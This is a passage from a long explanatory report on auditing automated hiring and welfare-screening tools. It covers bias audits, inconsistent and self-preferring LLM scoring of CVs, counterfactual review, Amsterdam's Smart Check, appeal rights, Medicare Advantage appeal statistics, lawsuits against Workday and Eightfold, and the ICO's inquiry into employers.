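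These figures show a difference in shortlisting, but Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether it came from the search terms, the software, the staff or the candidates' experience. The records had no information on qualifications or work experience, and 24% were missing the candidate's gender. The agency did not keep a record of the candidates the platform left out, and the supplier did not disclose how it matched people to jobs.

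The shortlisting gap between men and women also changed over time, shrinking from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022. An auditor would have reported a serious problem in 2017 but might have reported almost none in 2022, and neither result would have reliably predicted the following year's.

### Identical CVs with different scores

A tool can treat every group equally and still be unreliable. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International used free trials to test two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the group created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, based on its own past vacancies. Two staff members then submitted the same CV to every listing for one of the jobs.

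Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports that Talenteria scored the same legal CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 and the technologist CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal's scores were more consistent, with eight of the ten technologist applications getting 28%. When the testers gave the same scripted answers in 16 of Talenteria's AI video interviews, the scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

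The testers then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, a cut-off within the range of scores the legal CV had received. The filter did not apply even this rule consistently. It rejected two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it left three legal applications unsorted, including one with a score of 7.

A bias audit would probably miss this problem. If chance moves men and women across the cut-off equally often, the impact ratio is 1, but individuals still gain or lose interviews for no reason. An employer can measure the problem directly by scoring a few hundred CVs twice and counting how many people get a different result.

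Two CVs on two free trials cannot show how common such variation is. Talenteria (2026) acknowledged in its reply that scores may vary, and said that qualified recruiters may also weigh the same CV differently. Recruiters do disagree, but a score of 7.23 looks more precise than a recruiter's opinion. The company also said that it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and now lets recruiters override scores, which they could not do during the test. The new model needs its own test because it could be more or less consistent than the old one.

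### Models that prefer their own writing

Privacy International also had ChatGPT write a CV for each candidate from the job advertisement and a list of the candidate's previous jobs. Both platforms scored these CVs higher than the human ones, even though one had a placeholder instead of a degree. But the human CVs were deliberately brief and the ChatGPT versions repeated words from the advertisement, so the higher scores may only reflect matching keywords.

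In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common and had several language models produce new versions. The models then acted as recruiters and compared the versions. Even after the researchers controlled for quality, most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one. Preferences between different models' versions were less consistent.

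In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. If an auditor treated these as two groups, the impact ratio for people who wrote their own CVs would be between 0.81 and 0.63, close to or below the four-fifths line. Local Law 144 does not require this ratio to be calculated, because the groups are not defined by race or sex.

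Two simple remedies reduced the preference for AI-written CVs by 17% to 63%. One was to tell the model to ignore where a CV came from and consider only its content. The other was to take a majority vote with smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. The models tested were from the GPT-4o generation, so the size of the effect may differ in current tools. However, applicants and employers still often use the same few companies' models.

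This kind of bias can also appear without any change to the software. A tool that an employer tested on CVs from 2022 will now receive many written by chatbots, and applicants who write their own may drop down the list. A stability index might detect a general rise in scores, but the employer would have to compare chatbot-written CVs with the others to find the cause.

### Sending suspect decisions to reviewers

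Group statistics can show that a tool disadvantages women without showing which women lost an interview because of it. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a way to choose cases for human review. The method works in four steps:

1. It takes the person's original score, *s*(*x*).
2. It changes protected characteristics, such as sex and race, and their close stand-ins to the values of the advantaged group, leaves everything else alone and scores the person again as *s*(*x*′).
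3. It calculates the shift, Δ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′), and checks whether the change would move the person across the cut-off.
4. It puts the decisions with the largest shifts at the top of the reviewers' list.

In one of Barach's examples, a rejected person's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance. The accompanying explanation attributes 21.5 points of the roughly 38-point increase to sex, age and race. The rest is unexplained because the explanation comes from a simpler model that only approximates the real one.

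Barach tested the method on 14,653 census records and counted about 130 people as harmed, meaning that the change would have turned their rejection into an acceptance. The 5% of decisions with the largest shifts included 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% in a random selection. Reviewers who read about 730 files would therefore see some 70 harmed people instead of eight. But to find 80% of them, reviewers would have to read 34% of the files.

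The test is weaker than these figures suggest, because Barach defined harm by the same calculation that the method performs. The method could have listed all 130 people directly, so the result does not show that it would find discrimination a court would recognise. The data were also a poor substitute for hiring records. "Advancing" meant earning more than $50,000 a year, and a second dataset concerned criminal risk. Barach trained the scoring models and gave them protected characteristics such as race as inputs, whereas a commercial tool's scores are more likely to reflect race indirectly, through names, places or schools.

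Indirect signals are a problem for the method even in this test. Reversing every decision it flagged raised the women's impact ratio from 0.078 to only 0.449, because education and working hours were also related to sex. Random variation would be another problem. If a tool can give the same CV either 5.5 or 7.23, a one-point shift may have nothing to do with the change from female to male, so an employer would have to score each version several times and compare the averages.

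The method could still help direct reviewers' time, as long as they also read a random sample to look for problems it misses. Studies rarely evaluate usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. Zhao and Wei coded 40 works on AI recruitment and found none that did.

### Amsterdam's attempt to correct a model

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from Smart Check, a welfare system, before relying on it, and then checked whether the correction had worked. The system picked out welfare applications for staff to investigate. The city trained it on past investigations and left nationality and gender out of the data. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

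The model did not use applicants' nationality, but in tests it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, presumably because other details in the files were related to nationality. In response, the city's team reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more and others for less.

One common version of reweighting gives each case the weight *P*(*g*) × *P*(*y*) / *P*(*g*, *y*), where *g* is the person's group and *y* is the result of the investigation. Suppose 200 of 800 past investigations of Dutch applicants found a problem (25%), as did 100 of 200 investigations of other applicants (50%). A problem case from the smaller group gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.6, and a case without a problem gets 1.4. With the same formula applied to the larger group, both groups have a weighted rate of 30%, so details that merely indicate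 nationality are less useful to the model for predicting the result.

Reweighting reduced the bias in tests, and in 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. The model then showed a different bias, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city stopped the project.

One possible reason for the reversal is that the training data came from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants. A correction that suited the first group might not suit the second. Chance may also have contributed, since a short pilot produces few wrong flags in each group, so the measured rates are imprecise. In either case, good results on old data did not guarantee good results in use. The city learned this because it measured errors by group during the pilot and was willing to abandon a system it had spent years on.

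### From a warning to past decisions

Amsterdam and the Michigan hospital each took some of the steps that a full correction requires. For an employer with a ranking tool, the sequence would be:

1. **Set a threshold.** Before using the tool, the employer decides which results will trigger action, such as an impact ratio below 0.8 with an interval that excludes 1. A looser rule causes false alarms. With 12 independent monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.
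2. **Pause.** The employer stops sending rejections based on the score, and people read the files or the employer delays the decisions.
3. **Diagnose.** Someone checks each stage separately, since the fault may lie in the data, the model, the cut-off or the reviewers' choices.
4. **Repair or withdraw.** The provider retrains the model or the employer changes how it uses the scores. The employer then tests the result on new applicants, and abandons the tool if the problem remains or another one appears.
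5. **Re-examine past decisions.** The employer identifies the people whom the fault affected and offers them a new decision.

Nobody appears to publish figures on how often organisations take the last step of re-examining past decisions. Local Law 144 does not require this step, or any other action, after a poor audit result. The hospital had little to re-examine because its alerts concerned patients who needed care at that moment. In Amsterdam, a new decision could not undo an investigation that an honest applicant had already been through.

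Re-examination need not be a huge task if the records are good. If an employer discovers that its tool took five points off every woman's score, it can add the points back, sort the 10,000 applicants again and see who enters the top 400. If 40 women do, the employer has to contact only those 40, rather than all 9,600 applicants who were originally outside the top 400. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar recalculation for thousands of referrals in Allegheny County, but to study how staff had behaved.

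The employer may still prefer not to find out who wrongly lost an interview. If it identifies 40 women, they might sue, and the jobs have probably gone to others. If it waits until it has lawfully deleted the scores, nobody will be able to identify them. Applicants who suspect a mistake therefore cannot count on the employer to reopen their cases and may have to ask for a new decision themselves.

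## Appeals against a ranking, and what case statistics show

Suppose the software in the ICO's illustration misses an applicant's degree and ranks her 620th out of 10,000. If it had counted the degree, she would have ranked 310th and got one of the 400 interviews. Nobody at the company has noticed the mistake, so the rejection will stand unless she appeals.

### The stages of an appeal

Her appeal has to get through seven stages:

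1. Notice. The employer tells her that it has rejected her, that software ranked her application, and how and by when she can object.
2. Reasons. The employer explains that she scored 64, that the lowest score it invited was 71, and that the software found no degree.
3. Access to evidence. She sees the data that the software took from her CV, and can find out what she would have scored with the degree.
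4. An independent reviewer. Someone who did not make the first decision, and has the authority to change it, looks at her case.
5. A standard for success. The employer has settled in advance what an applicant must show in order to win.
6. A remedy. She gets an interview or something else of value.
7. Feedback. The reviewer reports the fault to the people who run the software, and they look for other applicants whose degrees it missed.

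Whether an applicant wins her appeal can depend on what she has to prove. If she only has to show that the software made a mistake about her degree, her certificate is enough. If she has to show that the mistake kept her from getting an interview, she also needs a recalculated score and the cut-off, which only the employer can supply. If she has to show that she would have got the job, she can't win, because nobody has interviewed her. The second standard seems reasonable as long as the employer recalculates the score.

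Feedback doesn't help the applicant who appealed any further, but it may help more people than the other six stages combined. If the software missed the degrees of 300 applicants and ten of them appeal, the employer can correct only those ten cases, or it can use the first appeal to find the other 299 applicants.

### Where challenges break down

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sorts the ways in which a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail into five types. In the recruitment example, they would look like this:

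| Type of failure | What happens to the applicant | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | She gets no reason for the rejection | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | She learns that her qualifications were too weak, but can't check what the software recorded | Access to the data and a way to test the system |
| Evidence without forum | She can prove the mistake, but nobody hears appeals | A compulsory route of appeal |
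| Forum without standards | A manager hears her appeal and can refuse it for any reason | Published standards |
| Standards without remedies | The employer admits the mistake and changes nothing | A duty to put it right |

The list starts with someone who knows about the decision, so it leaves out people who never receive a notice. It also omits the employer that corrects one case but leaves the fault in the software.

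Stewart then examined 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about jobs, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. The main obstacle was difficulty getting evidence in 126 cases (75%) and opacity in only 7%. Stewart warns that these shares may not match how common each obstacle is, because people given no reason for a decision may never bring a case.

Stewart searched two legal databases and sifted about 800 results, then added published actions by American regulators and cases from journalism, academic surveys and campaign groups' lists. Stewart included a case if an algorithm played a material part in a decision that harmed someone, if people had challenged it through formal channels, and if the records showed an outcome or enough of the history to classify. The sample therefore excludes private arbitration, informal settlements and most internal appeals,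 so an applicant's complaint to an employer would normally be missing.

People who obtained at least some evidence won 101 of their 109 finished cases, while those who obtained none won one of 11. Stewart rightly does not claim that evidence caused the wins. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Stewart included regulators' cases only if they ended in consent decrees, formal findings or settlements above $50,000, nearly all of which count as wins under the study's definition. Stewart also recorded borderline cases as having "partial" access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so strong cases were more likely to count as having evidence.

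The losing cases also differ from one another. Stewart records ten defeats in which the people suing had no access to evidence. In two of them, both against Uber, courts enforced arbitration agreements, so the drivers lost their chance of a public hearing. More data might not have changed that. Stewart was also the only person who classified the cases, and the paper treats a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates as having access to evidence in one place and as lacking it in another.

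Only 28 of the 168 cases ended up with no evidence at all, so people did get some evidence in at least 98 of the 126, for example through a court order or a regulator's investigation.

For employers, Stewart's most useful comparison is between people who received a detailed explanation and people who received none. Among those who had evidence, both groups won 94% of the time. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. That is a tiny sample, but the result makes sense. An applicant who is told she scored 64 because she had no relevant degree understands the decision, but without evidence she still can't show that the software misread her file.

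### Correcting a decision and doing better next time

Many explanations are designed for recourse, meaning they advise people on how to get a better result in future. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a rejected applicant who learns that one more internship would have got them to the interview stage. They distinguish this from contestability, which means having enough information to demand that the organisation revoke a decision it has already made.

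Recourse means advising applicants on what to change, which assumes the decision was correct. If the software missed an applicant's degree, advice to do an internship would have her work for a summer to make up for the software's mistake. Recourse also works poorly for rankings. If all 9,600 rejected applicants did another internship and reapplied, their scores would rise together and the company would still interview 400 people.

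Advice of this kind seldom exposes an error. Huang and Grote call it an inefficient way to find faults in data or computation, and note that contesting a decision puts the burden of finding the fault on the person affected. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove a similar result for three common types of explanation. Even assuming that people's intuitions about how the system should behave are right, a clash between the explanation and the intuition proves only that the model is wrong about somebody similar to the person affected. Most models are wrong about somebody, so a reviewer could accept the point and still uphold the rejection.

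Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards.

Incorrect data is the simplest ground for appeal. The applicant shows that the software used an incorrect fact and that the correct one would have changed the result. To do this, she needs to see her data and be able to rerun the model with the correction.

Conflicting models are a less familiar kind. Suppose that a provider trains 100 versions of its model on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting values, and that all 100 are about equally accurate. If 70 would reject her and 30 would accept her, then at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. More generally, if a share *p* of the versions would accept her, a version picked at random is wrong about her with a probability of at least

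min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

The split shows that her result depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to read the file. It doesn't show the chance that her rejection was wrong, though it is easy to misread that way. If rejection is the right answer, the 30 mistaken versions are the ones that would have accepted her, and the version the employer used got it right. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training many models would be a burden, and an employer that rents a tool couldn't do it at all.

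Overruling evidence is information that the system never considered. A student whom software flags for cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. A job applicant might explain a gap in her CV. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses all of it perfectly. Real reviewers often fail to do so, as did most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study.

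### Letting applicants test the system

Stewart, like Huang and Grote, would let people put their own questions to the model. Under Stewart's proposal, a rejected applicant has 30 days to ask for access and can then submit up to 50 altered versions of the application. The system returns a score and a percentile for each, without revealing how it works. The employer must use the version of the model that made the decision, and if it has not kept that version, the presumption favours the applicant.

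In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Changing her name from a Hispanic woman's to an English-sounding man's raises the original score to 0.58, still below the pass mark. Because the first change would have made her pass, she has grounds for an appeal, and the employer then has to justify the difference.

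For systems that produce rankings, Stewart proposes another trigger, a change of more than 15 percentile points, which is 1,500 places among 10,000 applicants. An applicant who ranked 3,000th and moved up 1,600 places after changing only a name would have strong evidence of a fault, but would still be 1,000 places short of an interview. The employer ought to investigate the tool, but the applicant would not benefit directly.

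The difficulty close to the cut-off is that chance alone may change the result. Stewart suggests, from informal testing, that the score for an unchanged application may drift by 2 to 5 percentile points. In this recruitment drive, that would be 200 to 500 places, enough to move the applicant ranked 620th past the cut-off without any correction. She would have to run each version of her application several times, so 50 attempts would not cover many versions.

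Stewart expects few people to use such a right, citing about 8 million disputes a year among 200 million Americans with active credit files. That comparison probably underestimates demand, because every applicant with testing rights would have just lost something, while most people with a credit file have not recently lost anything because of it.

### When someone else has the place

A loan applicant who proves a mistake can get the loan without anyone else losing theirs. The definitions in Freiesleben and colleagues' paper suit this case because they compare each person with a fixed threshold. When a ranking is used to fill 400 places, the threshold is the 400th-highest score, so it can move when anyone's score changes.

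This creates another ground for appeal that their three kinds of evidence don't cover. In the earlier example of five applicants, C lost an interview because of a mistake in D's score. The evidence was in D's file, which the employer can't simply give to a competing applicant. An independent reviewer could check D's file for C, but only if C had some reason to ask.

Correcting one applicant's score can also lose another applicant an interview. If the applicant with the missing degree moves from 620th to 310th, 310 people each drop one place, but only the person who was 400th loses an interview. That person did nothing wrong and did not benefit from any error in their own file. D, by contrast, got an interview because of five unearned points, although D is no more to blame.

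Appeals also push scores in one direction, because people may complain about a score that is too low, but nobody appeals against one that is too high. If an employer corrects only the scores that people challenge, applicants who complain will gradually take places from those who stay silent, including some whose own scores were too low.

There are four main remedies, and they divide the cost differently:

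| Remedy | What the successful applicant gets | Who bears the cost | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra place | An interview on top of the 400 | The employer | Places are cheap to add |
| Re-ranking | The position she should have had | Whoever drops below the cut-off | Nobody has used the places yet |
| Fresh decision | A new assessment, which may go against her | The employer, in staff time | Nobody can say what the right score was |
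| Compensation | Money | The employer | The place has gone |

An extra interview is usually the best remedy in hiring, because it takes the company perhaps an hour and doesn't displace the person ranked 400th. Adding a job, a council flat or a place in a full class is much harder. Re-ranking gives the most accurate list, but withdrawing an invitation creates a new grievance, so it suits faults that the employer finds before contacting anyone.

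A fresh decision suits complaints that a score was unfair, for example because it depended on the applicant's surname. A human reviewer has to assess the application without seeing that score. If the fault affected everyone's scores, reassessing only one appellant would judge that person by a different test from the other 9,999 applicants.

Compensation requires someone to put a value on a lost chance. If 400 people are interviewed for 100 jobs, each has on average a one in four chance of being hired. If the job would have paid the applicant £8,000 more than what she did instead, the lost interview was worth about £2,000 to her. A court might well calculate it differently, and a small company might rather pay £2,000 than repair its software.

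An employer can avoid much of the difficulty by deciding appeals early. It could fill 380 interview places at once and hold back 20 until the deadline for appeals has passed. If successful appeals don't fill all 20, the remaining places go to the next people on the list, who will have waited a couple of weeks.

None of these remedies helps people who don't know that they have lost anything. C sees only a rejection email, and some rankings don't produce even that. When a recruiter at Jobindex works through a ranked list, the people further down get no notice. Someone near the bottom of a list for home visits or training places may go on waiting. These people have no decision to appeal against, so the employer or agency has to look for mistakes itself, for instance by reading a random sample.

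### How many refusals do appeals correct?

Employers don't publish figures on appeals against rankings. The most comparable large set of figures comes from American health insurance. More than half of the members of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, now get their cover through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it.

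The latest full count is in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers at least partly changed their decision in 80.7% of the appeals.

The overturn rate sounds like a system that corrects its mistakes. Multiplying it by the appeal rate gives a different impression:

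0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

Appeals therefore changed about 9.3% of refusals, or some 380,000. More than 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

The same multiplication works for smaller groups. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives figures from the health department's inspector general on three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

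| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Kaiser Permanente's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
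| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

Appeals about nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as those about long-term care hospitals. But the share of all refusals changed on appeal differed by only four percentage points, because families of hospital patients appealed twice as often. Kaiser's plans reversed half of the decisions that people appealed, but this changed fewer than 1% of all refusals. An organisation that publishes only its overturn rate leaves out the share of all refusals changed on appeal, which matters more to most of the people it refused.

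The 9.3% also does not show what share of wrong refusals were corrected on appeal, because nobody checked the refusals that patients did not appeal. If every appeal was decided correctly, that share depends on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. It would be 100% if none were, about 30% if a quarter were, and 11.5% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred unappealed refusals would narrow this range a great deal.

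People with the strongest cases and the most persistent doctors are presumably more likely to appeal, so the unchallenged refusals are probably sounder than the challenged ones, but the size of the difference is unknown. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage. The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. The insurers did not have to say how many appeals they received, so nobody can work out what share of all refusals they reversed. The fall from 80.7% to 67%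 may not be real, since the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers and KFF calculated it differently.

The gap between Medicare Advantage and the other two programmes may arise because a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer when a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal. The other programmes have no such automatic step. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. KFF raises another possibility for nursing facility care, where insurers may expect few appeals and reverse a denial when it is appealed, because losing before the independent reviewer would lower the plan's public quality rating. Under either explanation, outside review changes how insurers handle cases that never reach the reviewer. However, the programmes cover different patients and treatments, so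 the comparison can't prove this effect.

Winning an appeal did not undo all of the harm, because a first refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by an average of five or six days. A similar delay could make a job applicant miss an interview.

Insurers judge each request against medical criteria rather than ranking patients, and approving one patient's treatment doesn't take a place from another. They use AI in some reviews, but the figures don't separate those from the rest. Patients also tend to know that the insurer has refused them, and they have a doctor who can argue for them. Rejected job applicants have neither advantage, so they are likely to appeal less often.

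The rates couldn't apply to a ranking in any case. If the 9,600 applicants without interviews appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage patients, there would be about 1,100 appeals and 890 successes, but the company has only 400 interviews. When the number of places is fixed, a high overturn rate can last only if appeals are rare, the employer keeps adding places, or applicants who win get something less than a place.

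### Lawsuits over applicant scores

When an employer offers no appeal, or a useless one, a rejected applicant can go to court. The US federal employment regulator sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, on behalf of older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Stewart explains that the regulator could compare results across many applicants and show that the software was filtering out older people, which one rejected tutor with one email could not have done. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, lost his challenge to the use of a risk score in his sentencing. The state's supreme court upheld its use in 2016, even though he could not check how the software had weighed his data.

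The case that could affect the most applicants is *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action from 2023 against a company whose software many large employers use to screen applications. The plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). If that is right, each employer rejected him only once, and he had no single employer to appeal to about all the rejections.

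On 22 June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco let most of the latest claims against Workday go ahead, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws don't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. The judge held that the laws can apply to them because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim under federal disability law that the software can reject people over signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it. Claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

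The ruling only allows the plaintiffs to try to prove these claims. Workday says the claims are false, and that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. A lawsuit that survives this stage can force a company to disclose records that no applicant could get by asking. The case has taken three years to get this far, and the jobs were filled long ago, though a win might still bring money and changes to the software.

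Lawsuits over hiring software are still rare, and experts told Reuters that one reason may be that many applicants don't know when an employer has used it. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June argued against enforcing the rule on practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. Complaints about biased scores usually rely on that rule, so its enforcement may depend more on private claims.

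*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which does not depend on proving discrimination, concerns whether a company that scores job applicants is producing consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for its rules on credit files. Mills described the question as still open in October 2026. If the answer is yes, an employer would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute mistakes with the company that produced it.

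Applicants would then find out about the score before the interviews had gone to other people, so the applicant with the missing degree could have the record corrected in time. The act would do less for someone whose data were accurate but whose score was unfair. As Stewart notes of credit decisions, it gives people the factors behind a refusal but no way to test whether a correction would have changed the result.

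## Regulators' inquiries, surveys and interviews

Regulators can ask employers how they use ranking software, and researchers can interview the recruiters who work with it, whereas rejected applicants may wait years for a lawsuit to reveal this information. These inquiries and interviews depend on respondents' memory and candour, but they describe ordinary workplaces rather than experiments in which researchers plant errors or randomise who sees a score.

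### How the ICO questioned employers

The ICO collected its evidence for *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the report's introduction, it contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use automated recruitment tools. It found them through web searches and customer case studies on more than ten providers' websites, then checked the employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. It met 16 of them by video and corresponded with the other 21 by email. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also read privacy notices, risk assessments and other records.

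Most of the employers thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions. The ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were, and wrote to them with its reasons and recommendations. All 16 agreed to act, and the ICO asked them for further information to demonstrate this. The ICO had not seen clear evidence of automated decisions at the other 21, but that does not confirm that their human review was real.

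The ICO's figure of 16 out of 37 (43%) is not an estimate for all British employers, because the ICO picked likely users of the tools. Taking part was also voluntary, so employers could choose what to show. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. That is close to the ICO's figure, but Zinc counted people who said they automated rejections, whereas most employers in the ICO's inquiry believed they did not make automated decisions.

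### Real review for green candidates, a rubber stamp for red ones

Employers usually argued that a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement only if the manager has the authority and competence to change each decision and really considers whether to do so. Its case study of the red, amber and green dashboard shows that a manager can meet this test for some candidates but not others in the same round.

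| Score | What the manager does | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Gives these candidates priority and weighs up their answers | Human decision, with the score as support |
| Amber | Reviews some of them | Depends on whether the manager reviewed that candidate |
| Red | Glances at them and rejects them | Solely automated |

The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scores or the answers behind them. When there were many applications, employers could not consistently show how they prevented this. Careful review therefore goes to the applicants the software already favours. An auditor who read only the managers' training material would not notice the problem.

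The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, another chapter of the report, describes an employer that used a similar set of colours for a chat-based assessment. A red score did not necessarily rule a candidate out, but the employer did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates who scored red, though this would be easy to count. If thousands of candidates scored red and none advanced, the colour probably determined the result. A few job offers would be harder to interpret, because reviewers might have read only those candidates' files.

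The ICO does not count an employer's staff choosing the traits and weights behind a score as involvement in the decision, because they do this long before anyone applies. In its example of a process with sufficient human involvement, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult the CVs, and then decides about each person.

"Kill questions" are yes-or-no questions that filter people out at the start, for instance if they have no right to work in the UK or lack a required qualification. The ICO does not regard the result as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. On this view, someone who accidentally clicks "no" has no right under these rules to ask for a human review, although a person could fix the mistake in seconds. Employers could avoid the problem by asking applicants to check their answers before rejecting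 them.

### Notices, complaints and bias checks

Some employers provided good information, including privacy notices written specifically for recruitment and explanations in rejection emails. Others sent candidates to the software provider's privacy policy, which could not describe how that employer used the tool. The ICO found little evidence that employers explained a tool's logic, its accuracy or the likely consequences for candidates. Many seemed to think a general privacy notice also met the separate duty to tell people about the decision taken in their own case.

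One notice said only that screening "may be automated". Another employer disclosed in its notice that it made automated decisions, and linked to an online form for requesting human review, but it never directed candidates to the notice during recruitment. The form was probably of little use to most of them, as was the right to human intervention at the employer with no procedure for handling requests.

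The ICO's findings on complaints are less consistent. It reports in its summary that many employers had standard procedures for contesting recruitment decisions and getting a person to intervene, and calls this a good basis to build on. But in its detailed chapter it gives only limited examples, including two employers that offered human review for disputes in general. Perhaps few of the many employers with a complaints address had a process designed for challenging a score.

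Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely questioned a decision, and the ICO could not tell why from its evidence. Candidates may have accepted the result, not known that software was involved, or seen no point in objecting. An employer could learn more by putting a clear link to human review in the rejection emails of a random half of applicants. If requests rose sharply in that half, the earlier silence did not mean that candidates were satisfied.

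The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells jobseekers that they can ask for an explanation and a human review. They can do so even if the employer has not acknowledged that it automates decisions, but an employer that believes its managers make the decisions may refuse.

In one chapter, the ICO writes that many employers reported questioning developers about their bias tests, running trials or monitoring results. In its summary, however, it says that only a few outliers regularly reviewed outcomes for bias and that many employers had not fully assessed whether their processes were fair. The difference may arise because asking a provider about its tests is much easier than testing one's own results. Most tools included a question about candidates' demographic characteristics, and employers used the answers only to monitor bias. The question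 was optional, so these checks could have the same gaps as New York's audits.

The inquiry was not an audit, and the ICO named no employers or tools, so outsiders cannot compare products or check whether a particular employer improved. The ICO examined organisations' processes, not what happened to candidates. Employers told it that automation had made hiring faster, produced better final-stage candidates and helped them keep staff, but it did not measure these benefits. It also did not estimate how many suitable people had red scores, so its evidence that managers neglected low scorers is much stronger than any conclusion about how many good applicants they missed.

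### The two options for employers

The ICO says employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or make solely automated decisions and provide the safeguards in Article 22C, such as human review on request.

The second option is likely to take less staff time. In the ICO's illustration of 10,000 applications, reading each one for a minute would take about 167 hours, and a minute may not be enough for meaningful involvement. If the employer instead automated the rejections and spent 15 minutes on each request for review, it would use fewer hours unless more than about 670 people asked, or 7% of the 9,600 who don't get interviews. Employers say that few people complain.

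Reading every file gives some chance of reconsideration to applicants who would not ask for a review, while review on request gives a longer look to those who know their rights and use them. Neither option requires the employer to find out how many suitable people it still misses.

The ICO had already found in 2024 that employers could use scores to make decisions even when providers had designed them only as support. It made almost 300 recommendations to providers and developers that year, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). A provider may tell customers to use the score only as advice, but the new inquiry suggests that the way an employer organises its staff can undermine that instruction, because the provider can't make a busy manager open the red files.

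### Recruiters who feel in control

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters and others who hire people between September and December 2025. All of them had used generative AI, the kind that produces text, in hiring. Most said that they made the decisions and that AI only helped with minor tasks. Their descriptions of the work often suggested otherwise:

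| Job | How the recruiter saw AI's role | What the recruiter described |
|---|---|---|
| Director of recruitment | AI makes no "real decisions" | AI turns a conversation with the hiring manager into interview questions and scoring criteria, which need little further work |
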